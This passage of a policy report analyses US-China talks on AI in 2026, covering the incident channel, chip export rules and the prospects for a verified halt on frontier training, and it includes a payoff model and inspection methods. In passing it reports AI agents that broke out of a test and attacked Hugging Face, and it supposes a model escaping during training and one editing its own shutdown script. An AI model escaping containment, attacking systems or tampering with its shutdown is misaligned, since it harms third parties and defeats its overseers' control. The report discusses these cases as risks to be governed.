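The accounts are compatible, since keeping AI under human control would include military AI. Xi may well have accepted a specific sentence that Xinhua left out, as the Foreign Ministry's summary of his Shanghai speech left out his warning about loss of control. But Xinhua printed only a phrase he had already used in July. Bessent also had a reason to make the agreement sound firm, because he was presenting it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

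A third report is even vaguer. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cites Fox News. Until Beijing confirms a text, the November understanding is an American description of a Chinese commitment, which makes it weaker evidence than the 2024 nuclear understanding.

Even as Bessent described it, the understanding does not require anyone to slow AI development. He said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

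### From weapons to frontier models

China has been more willing to limit the use of military AI than its development. It proposed a ban on using autonomous weapons and agreed that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it has asked only for restraint in development. This approach lets an army continue developing weapons without admitting inspectors to its laboratories. China's civilian rules also focus on use, with the heaviest requirements falling on companies that offer AI services to the public.

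One objection to a cap on computing power like the one Scher and colleagues drafted is that it would stop harmless systems along with dangerous ones. The Chinese delegation gave much the same reason in 2022 for opposing general bans on autonomous weapons.

The United States and Russia share this preference and have resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons more openly than China has. The military record may therefore reflect how great powers treat promising weapons rather than how Beijing treats AI.

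China also belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of chemical weapons and allows international inspections of chemical plants. China can therefore accept both a development ban and foreign inspection in some cases. But chemical weapons had lost much of their military value by the 1990s, whereas China's planners expect AI to transform the economy.

An autonomous weapon does damage when somebody uses it, so a ban on use works if armies obey it. A ban on use would come too late for a frontier model that escaped during training. A government that believed its own warnings about loss of control would therefore have good reason to limit the development of such models, even if it had refused to limit the development of autonomous weapons.

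Advocates of a halt could draw on China's 2022 weapons list. Three of its characteristics (no human control, no way to stop the machine, and abilities beyond what people expect) are close to what Western campaigners fear from superintelligence. China has thus accepted in writing that being unable to control a machine can be part of the case for banning it. A ban on superintelligence in similar terms would be familiar to Chinese diplomats. But they might insist, as they did with weapons, that a system meet every condition at once, which nobody could show about a model before training it.

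The Geneva talks are still discouragingly slow. Chinese diplomats suggested their protocol in 2018, and the experts now have until 2028 to produce an instrument that may not be binding. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained after the November conference that states were content to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If Beijing also wanted an agreed definition before negotiating a ban on superintelligence, developers could build it while diplomats were still defining it.

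## The AI talks between Beijing and Washington

China and the United States have also held bilateral talks on AI, separate from the multilateral Geneva weapons talks. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. President Trump also announced "joint guardrails", which neither government has described. Nothing the two governments have published limits the training of AI systems.

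| Meeting | Result on AI | What the governments left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Almost everything |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | A plan for talks between the two governments | Topics, participants and date |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | A promise of closer cooperation; in the American account, joint guardrails and human involvement in major military actions | What the guardrails are and when they start |

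### From Geneva to Beijing

Beijing was at first reluctant to discuss AI. Someone who worked on the issue for the Biden administration recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Americans pushed hard to get AI onto the leaders' agenda and met "a cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls. By this account, they later agreed to talk because the world expected the two strongest powers to lead and because China had little to lose by talking.

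The two delegations then met in Geneva in May 2024 with different aims. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Carnegie judges that the meeting made no meaningful progress. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* is more positive and credits the meeting with the understanding on nuclear weapons that Xi and Biden reached six months later. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

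They returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home, Trump confirmed that the presidents had discussed AI guardrails, but The Next Web noted that no signed text appeared. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

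Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said they would aim to keep powerful AI models out of the hands of non-state actors. The two governments can easily share this goal because it restrains other people. It could still be awkward for Beijing, since anyone, including a criminal gang, can download the open models that China promotes. China's official announcement did not specify any topics. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, suggested a wider agenda when he said that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". Like Vice-Premier Ding's remarks at Davos, this assumed that AI development would continue.

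AI Safety in China collected more specific ideas from Chinese scholars. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects, such as methods of testing AI and ways to communicate about incidents. She warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured exchanges on incidents and testing, but said that China would not accept rules for assessing risk if the United States alone had defined them. Bessent proposed both subjects in the autumn, so parts of his agenda also had support among Chinese scholars.

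In May, Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. In the meantime, he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A negotiator who believes this might want an agreement on accidents but has little reason to want one on the speed of AI development. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote shortly before the September summit that earlier talks had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated disputes.

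### The September agreement

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) described that week's talks as the first AI dialogue between the two governments, presumably meaning the first under the May agreement.

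At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House published the results late the next evening. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes its description of a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence). The next exchange was due by November. Both governments also confirmed an AI safety channel, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

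Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, immediately wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Beijing disagreed, and on 28 September Guo again called the United Nations the main channel for AI governance.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
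| September: purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Maintain communication, as a route to AI that is good for all |
| September: incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A channel, also confirmed |
| September: place in global governance | Must not lead to it | Adds to it, with the UN as main channel |
| November: agreement | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in major military actions | Greater cooperation on AI |
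| November: what Xi said | He wants guardrails too | The two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

In September the two accounts differ mainly over what the talks are for. In November they also differ over what the presidents agreed.

### One dialogue with two names

Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use his term. China's own statement of 26 September nevertheless called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, which falls short of adopting it. Guo then spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to the English version in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges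 with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said in November that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but in Xinhua's account of their meeting that week, Xi still talked about artificial intelligence.

The American term "super intelligence" (SI) covers all AI. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, explains it as what people commonly call artificial intelligence. Trump uses it the same way. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that Americans had invented SI and that it was already creating prosperity, which would make no sense if he meant a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything.

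People who follow the debate about a halt can easily misread the term "super intelligence", because Washington uses it more broadly than the Statement on Superintelligence does. The Statement calls for a ban on a kind of system that nobody has built. In Washington's usage, a ban on super intelligence would also include the software that reads a hospital's scans, and a dialogue on super intelligence may never cover the systems that the signatories fear. The two governments would have to agree on what the word meant in both languages before they could write a limit into a text.

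### Bessent's plan and the incident channel

Bessent set out what he wanted from the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He also said the governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems", but told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

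An exchange on testing would be modest, since each government would presumably keep testing its own country's models and could learn from the other's methods without disclosing any results. It could still help advocates of a conditional halt, because two governments cannot agree to stop at a danger sign until they have similar ways of finding it. Their tests now differ greatly, since many Chinese tests check whether a model complies with domestic law and political values. Testing before release, like China's rules, would also miss a model that escapes during training.

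Bessent's language on human judgment is close to Xi's "always under human control", and the two governments agree most easily on this point. Neither has said what a developer must do if people are losing that control.

The incident channel could do more good. If AI agents broke out of a test at an American company and started attacking computers at a Chinese port, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chinese engineers might trace the attack to the United States but be unable to tell whether it was an accident or an act of war. Xiao described this danger in May. If an American official called to explain what had happened and how to block the agents, Beijing would be less likely to retaliate.

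The call would help only if the company had promptly told its own government and that government was willing to admit the failure. The call would not require the company to stop training the model. Early warnings might also never reach the channel, because the American proposal of September covered incidents that threaten national security, and a model that edits its own shutdown script in a laboratory has not yet threatened another country. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

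There is no public evidence that the channel works yet. In his November speech, Bessent spoke of an agreement to establish it, and VOA noted that he did not say whether it was operating. The press reports from Shenzhen nine days later do not mention an opening, a test call or a named office at either end. Xi did not mention the channel or model testing in the remarks that the Global Times relayed from Xinhua.

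### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Earlier American controls focused on chips shipped to China, so a Chinese company could get around them by renting the same chips in a data centre abroad and training its model there over the internet. The new rule limits such rentals. It also increases scrutiny of processor exports to several countries, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint.

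The Commerce Department issued the rule, but officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's department therefore helped draft new limits on Chinese computing power in the same weeks he was preparing talks with Beijing on shared risks. He saw no contradiction, and after the summit he described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, The Straits Times reported.

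China's foreign and commerce ministries protested. Guo said on 17 November that Washington had overstretched the concept of national security, a complaint Xi had also made in Shanghai in July. Guo called the measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said they went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

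Beijing did not cancel the summit, however. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Xi broke with decades of protocol to have Trump welcomed at the airport with a hug, and referred only indirectly to the chip rule in their talks. Alicia García Herrero of Natixis told the newspaper that Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions within the American administration and saw Trump as their best hope of stopping them. Chinese officials were evidently willing to keep talking about AI safety during the chip dispute, at least for a few days.

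The rule is the only step described here that could slow AI development, and it would slow only China's. Beijing has grounds to object under either meaning of the equal right to develop AI. Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling it none.

### What the guardrails are

Trump announced the guardrails at the same press conference, a day after seeing Xi. "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", he said, adding that super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply in each country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. NPR presented the announcement as a change of course for Trump and linked it to a series of technical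 outages in the United States, after which he had replaced the White House cyber director.

Some press reports use a different phrase, "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) put it in quotation marks on 19 November, the day before Trump's press conference, without attributing it to anyone. Neither government has published a document under that name. The phrase most likely refers to the vague agreement that Trump announced the next day, and perhaps to the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described. It does not show that there is an accord by that name or that the presidents settled on a minimum standard for AI companies.

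China has confirmed much less than Trump announced. In the Chinese account, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI, and Xi called for communication and coordination against its risks. This is compatible with future guardrails, but it does not commit China to negotiate any. Trump's announcement is therefore weak evidence of what Xi had accepted.

### Washington's own position

The American government opposes a slowdown more openly than the Chinese government does. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's essay. At the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He then vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

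At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders chaired by Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said AI was "almost completely good", though it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully. According to the text printed by The Daily Jagran (2026), he continued: "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two presidents' positions.

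Trump rejected "anything to control" AI on Thursday and announced guardrails on Friday, and the two positions are hard to reconcile. He may distinguish rules made by two presidents from rules made by international organisations, as his phrase "the two of us" suggests. Kratsios made the same distinction in September when he accepted dialogue but not global governance. But a guardrail has to control something to be useful, so this distinction only partly resolves the contradiction. Most likely, Trump has in mind light measures such as the incident channel and the military understanding, which would leave American companies free to train what they like.

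### Where the two governments differ

Neither government has offered to slow AI development, and each expects to gain from it. They disagree about rules and who should make them. Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who also sits on the Politburo and so outranks the spokespersons, said on 23 October that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". He was speaking to American visitors, a co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees and a *New York Times* columnist, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

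Wang's proposal seems to conflict with China's demand that all countries take part in writing the rules, unless Beijing and Washington would prepare a draft that other governments then negotiated at the United Nations. Smaller countries might not find this much more equal than Amodei's plan, although China would at least take part from the start.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | Has neither endorsed nor rejected it | Trump rejects it |
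| Rules for all countries | Wants them, through the UN | Rejects them |
| Rules between the two | Calls for coordination | Trump has announced "joint guardrails" |
| Human control | Over all AI, always | Human judgment in command, especially in major military actions |
| Access to chips | Opposes American limits | Tightened them in November |

China's position is more compatible with a halt than Trump's, because the common rules it calls for could in principle include a limit on training. But Xi and Wang have not said what their rules would contain, and they risk little by calling for them while Washington refuses. Only Trump has announced a joint restriction, though a vague one. If his officials brought a specific proposal, Beijing's response would show whether it wanted rules or mainly wanted credit for asking for them.

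The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, according to the Greek site myportal.gr. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any details of the guardrails are more likely to come from a private meeting between the two delegations than from the summit's declaration.

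## Whether Beijing would accept a negotiated halt

No government is known to have offered China a halt. Beijing would very probably refuse one that left American chip controls in place. Its response to a verified limit on both China and the United States is much harder to predict, because it depends on how far behind Chinese leaders think they are and how dangerous they think AI is.

### What MIRI's memo shows

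MIRI, which wants a long halt, has collected encouraging Chinese statements in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The version of 13 October 2026 has 13 entries, one more than in July. The new entry quotes TC260's warning about AI that accelerates its own development. In July, MIRI introduced Xi's Shanghai speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control", but in October it dropped that description and only quoted him.

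MIRI says the statements show a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI", which is a much weaker claim than that China would stop. Sorted by their main point, the entries support the weaker claim:

| Main point | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation or common rules | Ding Xuexiang, Li Qiang, the Foreign Ministry, the Bletchley Declaration, CnAISDA, Xiao Qian | 6 |
| A danger, or the need for human control | Xi in Shanghai, TC260, Zhang Jun, Zeng Yi at the Security Council, Zeng and Xue Lan on a panel | 5 |
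| A limit on one use of AI | Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons | 1 |
| A halt | Zeng's signature on the 2023 pause letter | 1 |

Among the officials, Zhang Jun came closest to proposing a limit on training. He wanted governments to "regulate the development of AI" and to evaluate systems over their "entire life cycle", which would include training, but he proposed no limit. On the April 2026 panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. That is a reason for a prohibition, but Zeng does not call for one in the quoted remarks.

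MIRI's memo omits some better evidence that Beijing might accept a halt, including the conditional halt in the 2024 Beijing red lines and Yao's signature on the October 2025 call for a prohibition. It also omits evidence against, including the Foreign Ministry's September replies and the passage on equal rights in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a document it quotes. The memo is good evidence that Beijing will hold talks, but it does little to show that those talks would lead Beijing to accept a halt.

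CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, draws the opposite lesson from one of MIRI's examples, the 2024 nuclear understanding. It calls the understanding sensible but not a template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development, which it thinks Beijing is "far less likely" to accept. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, asks in *China is scared of AI* why China would agree to a slowdown if its leaders do not think a crisis is imminent. Chan writes that Chinese companies believe rapid AI self-improvement is still far off, and that policymakers seem to agree.

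### How far behind China is

The appeal of a halt depends partly on the gap between American and Chinese models, which analysts measure in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts how many months one country's models take to match the other's. Business Today (2026) and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) report estimates from Stanford University and Bloomberg Intelligence that compare test scores. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports a figure from David Sacks, the former White House AI chief. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, contains the most recent estimates.

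| Estimate | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |
| Stanford, best models | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI, open models behind closed ones | From January 2026 | Four months on average |
| Sacks | June 2026 | Six to nine months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench test | October 2026 | 3% |
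| Tom's Hardware, Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | 47 points against 65 |
| Tom's Hardware, overall | November 2026 | Three to six months, perhaps growing to nine |

Epoch's comparison of open and closed models is only a rough guide to the difference between the two countries, although many of the best open models are Chinese.

Months are a more useful measure of the gap between American and Chinese models than percentages, because they suggest how long American developers could stop before a Chinese competitor drew level. Half a year is a reasonable central estimate, and the gap has probably grown since the summer. The gap looks smaller in percentages, partly because the leading models score close together on some tests. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, yet only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. On the Artificial Analysis index, the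 best Chinese model was 28% below the best American one, though a recent change in the index's method explains part of that difference.

### China's computing power

Specialists agree that China is short of advanced chips, but they give no reliable national total. Practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026) that Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Nvidia chips in other countries. The American chip-access rule of November targets this use of chips abroad. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that if the company lost all its overseas computing, the interval between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business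 Times). Capacity inside China could not make up for the lost computing.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them together, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD.

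That would be more than enough to break the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. According to Tom's Hardware, the Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's new chips, has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision suitable for some training. A full SuperPoD of these chips running at 40% of its peak would perform about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half days. China's chip shortage would therefore not keep it below such a limit, and inspectors would have to watch Chinese hardware as closely as American hardware.

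### Why Beijing might refuse

A halt could lock in the American lead. Chan writes that Chinese companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap, and a freeze would stop them partway. A common ceiling for both countries would answer this objection, and a long halt might even favour China. Graylin and colleagues cite congressional projections that China will be able to make chips equal to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. Their Chinese contacts expect usable domestic EUV machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, in about five years. If a halt lasted ten years and did not restrict chipmaking, China could resume AI development with much better hardware, which American officials would see as a reason to refuse.

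The chip controls also make American calls for restraint look like attempts to contain China. Qi (2026) reported in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts thought both sides of the American debate aimed to hold China back. Graylin heard in Shanghai that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. Several people told him that Washington would give China more chips if it really cared about safety, because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly.

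This suspicion applies much more to Amodei's plan than to MIRI's, which would end the United States' lead. Chinese officials could test an American offer by asking whether American laboratories would stop on the same day and under the same inspections as Chinese ones.

Beijing would still have reason to doubt what Washington would do next. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down. None had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, Beijing can expect Washington to keep tightening the controls during a slowdown.

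Growth is another reason to refuse. Gao Wen, who called development "paramount", also said regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But most of the growth Beijing plans comes from wider use of AI, which a halt on frontier training would allow. Chinese developers might even gain customers, because their low prices would be more attractive if American models stopped improving. Graylin reports that these developers earn little from text models at home and depend increasingly on sales abroad, where low prices are one of their advantages.

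Finally, neither government trusts the other to comply. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. He points to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which Washington and Moscow signed while expecting to remain adversaries. It is a good precedent for an incident channel but less useful for a halt, because nobody outside a data centre can see what its chips are computing in the way that a captain can see a hostile ship coming too close.

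### Why Beijing might agree

Xi and TC260 have both named loss of control as a danger, so Beijing could present a halt as consistent with its own warnings. The specialists who went to Shanghai disagree about how much these warnings matter. Graylin thinks proposals based on loss of control are "unlikely to gain traction" because regulators still focus on information security and companies treat safety as a matter of compliance. Triolo saw a major change in thinking since 2025 and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

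Both may be right, since Graylin was describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was mostly describing research institutes. Companies and regulators would have to carry out a halt, but Xi would decide whether to agree to one, so his view matters more. He has not said whether he thinks the danger is near.

China might also gain by stopping a competitor that is ahead. This argument is strongest if the first country to build superintelligence wins a lasting advantage. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, thinks Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. If she is right, Chinese leaders would not concede much to stop the American laboratories. They would concede more if they came to share Amodei's view of the stakes.

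The Communist Party has its own reasons to fear AI. Chan lists deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that contradict the Party's position on Taiwan, and a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. Beijing can deal with most of these by controlling what companies release, and it already requires them to register and test most new public models. A superintelligent system would be a different kind of problem, because the Party tolerates no rival power and could hardly accept a machine it could not control. But the same fear could persuade the Party to build such a system first, under its own supervision.

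Beijing also did not rule out a reciprocal limit in its September replies, though a government can stay silent without committing to anything. Gao's remarks in Hong Kong in December are more informative. He said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is close to a trigger for a conditional halt, and Gao is a prominent opponent of slowing down. Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. To work, Gao's restriction would then have to apply before anyone was certain that a model would cross them.

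### A game with two countries

This simple model uses invented numbers to illustrate how these arguments interact. Suppose the first country to build a much more powerful AI gains 10 points, and each country loses 3 points from the danger if anyone keeps building. Suppose also that the United States has a large lead, so it has an 80% chance of winning a race and China has a 20% chance. China's result comes first in each cell.

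| | United States pauses | United States continues |
|---|---|---|
| China pauses | 0, 0 | −3, 7 |
| China continues | 7, −3 | −1, 5 |

If both countries continue, China can expect 20% of 10 points, minus 3 for the danger, or −1. The United States can expect 8 points minus 3, or 5. Each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does. But China would prefer a halt that both countries kept, since 0 is better than −1, while the United States would prefer the race.

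The next table varies the danger and the gap. With a small gap, China's chance of winning rises to 40%. Each figure is the value China or the United States can expect from a race, and a country prefers a verified halt if its figure is below zero.

| Danger to each country | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 7: neither wants a halt | 3, 5: neither wants a halt |
| 3 | −1, 5: only China wants a halt | 1, 3: neither wants a halt |
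| 7 | −5, 1: only China wants a halt | −3, −1: both want a halt |

Greater danger makes both countries more willing to stop. A larger American lead makes China more willing and the United States less so, so widening the lead would not necessarily make a mutual halt easier. This does not undermine Amodei's argument for a large lead, because he wants a slowdown that American companies could begin without China.

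The danger in the table is the danger each government perceives. Chan's objection corresponds to a case where Chinese leaders put it at 1 and American leaders put it at 7. China would then refuse even with a large gap.

A halt might also leave China worse off than the zero in the table. Suppose that American companies kept better models and chips throughout, and that this lowered China's score for a halt by 2 points. With a danger of 3 and a large gap, China would then prefer the race, which scores −1, to a halt, which scores −2. Removing the disadvantage, perhaps by relaxing chip controls, would make China prefer the halt.

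Even where both governments are frightened enough to want a halt, each has an incentive to cheat. With a danger of 7, a country that secretly continued while the other stopped would get 10 − 7 = 3, which is better than 0. An agreement would therefore need verification.

### What inspectors would see

Governments could check compliance in three main ways, and each would require China to reveal something it now keeps to itself.

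| Method | What it could catch | What it could miss | What China would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Large undeclared stocks | Chips made or smuggled in secret; what registered chips are computing | The output of its chip factories and the location of its chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Forbidden training on declared chips | Hidden sites, and military sites if the agreement exempts them | The work of its leading laboratories and their customers |
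| Monitoring of power use | Very large undeclared sites | Smaller or scattered training runs | Electricity records, including those of sensitive sites |

A chip register would require each country to list who owns every advanced chip and where it is. China would have to declare Nvidia chips that reached it in breach of American export controls, so it would probably want an amnesty first. China would also disclose how many chips Huawei can make, which American officials want to know for other reasons. The register would also have to cover chips rented abroad. The United States is already collecting some of this information, because under the November rule some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, VOA reports.

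Inspection is the most reliable method and the most intrusive. Inspectors need access to a cluster's records, or to measuring equipment on its chips, to tell whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Chinese officials would worry about espionage, and so would American companies hosting foreign inspectors. Governments could reduce the problem by using inspectors from third countries and equipment that records the amount and type of computation but not its content. China already admits international inspectors to civilian nuclear sites.

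Power use is the easiest to monitor from outside, through satellite images and grid records, but it reveals only very large training runs. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the site would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which would be easy to hide in an industrial district. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month would need about 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts, and would be very hard to hide. Power monitoring could therefore help enforce a high limit, but enforcing one as low as MIRI's would depend on the register and the inspectors.

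Beijing would also have to control its own provinces. According to Graylin, local governments give AI companies office space and some computing power, and their leaders' careers depend on jobs, growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor might well protect a successful local laboratory from inspectors. Local officials protected polluting factories in this way until the central government sent its own inspection teams. An agreement would probably need similar teams for AI, so the Chinese leadership would have to want compliance, not just permit it.

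### Terms that might change the answer

Relief from American restrictions is the most obvious thing to offer Beijing. Graylin ranked the requests he heard in Shanghai by how often and how strongly people made them. The top request was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. People also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which they considered more achievable than access to EUV machines. Nobody asked for Huawei's removal, because the company regards its listing as permanent.

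But nobody in Graylin's account offered a halt in return. He recommends a smaller exchange, in which Washington would conditionally remove a few companies from its lists and the two countries would agree on tests and a vocabulary for incidents. The Carnegie Endowment opposes any trade of chips for safety commitments and calls a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. It prefers narrow talks on the most extreme risks, which it thinks both sides now take seriously.

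Carnegie's objection is persuasive if China offers only vague promises of safer AI, because it could keep the chips without honouring them. The objection is weaker for a verified halt. Washington could sell chips only to monitored data centres, where Chinese companies would use them to run existing models. This would help Beijing spread AI through the economy, and inspectors could check whether companies used the chips for forbidden training. The United States would still worry about military use, and China would probably demand assurance that Washington would not cut off supplies once the chips were installed.

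Beijing would find other terms easier to accept. Several of Graylin's contacts, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the nuclear inspection agency and perhaps linked to the UN. Setting the same limit for all parties and letting China help write the rules would meet Beijing's objections about equality. Altman has appealed to the leaders' vanity by suggesting that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

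Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democrats, wanted American negotiators to raise loss of control and the pace of development directly with Beijing, though it did not expect a treaty. Asking would at least produce an official answer, which the quotations in MIRI's memo cannot provide.

An accident might do more than any of these terms to persuade Beijing. CFR points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban within nine months. China's leaders have had no comparable experience with AI. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed some Chinese officials, but it began in an American laboratory and hit an American company.
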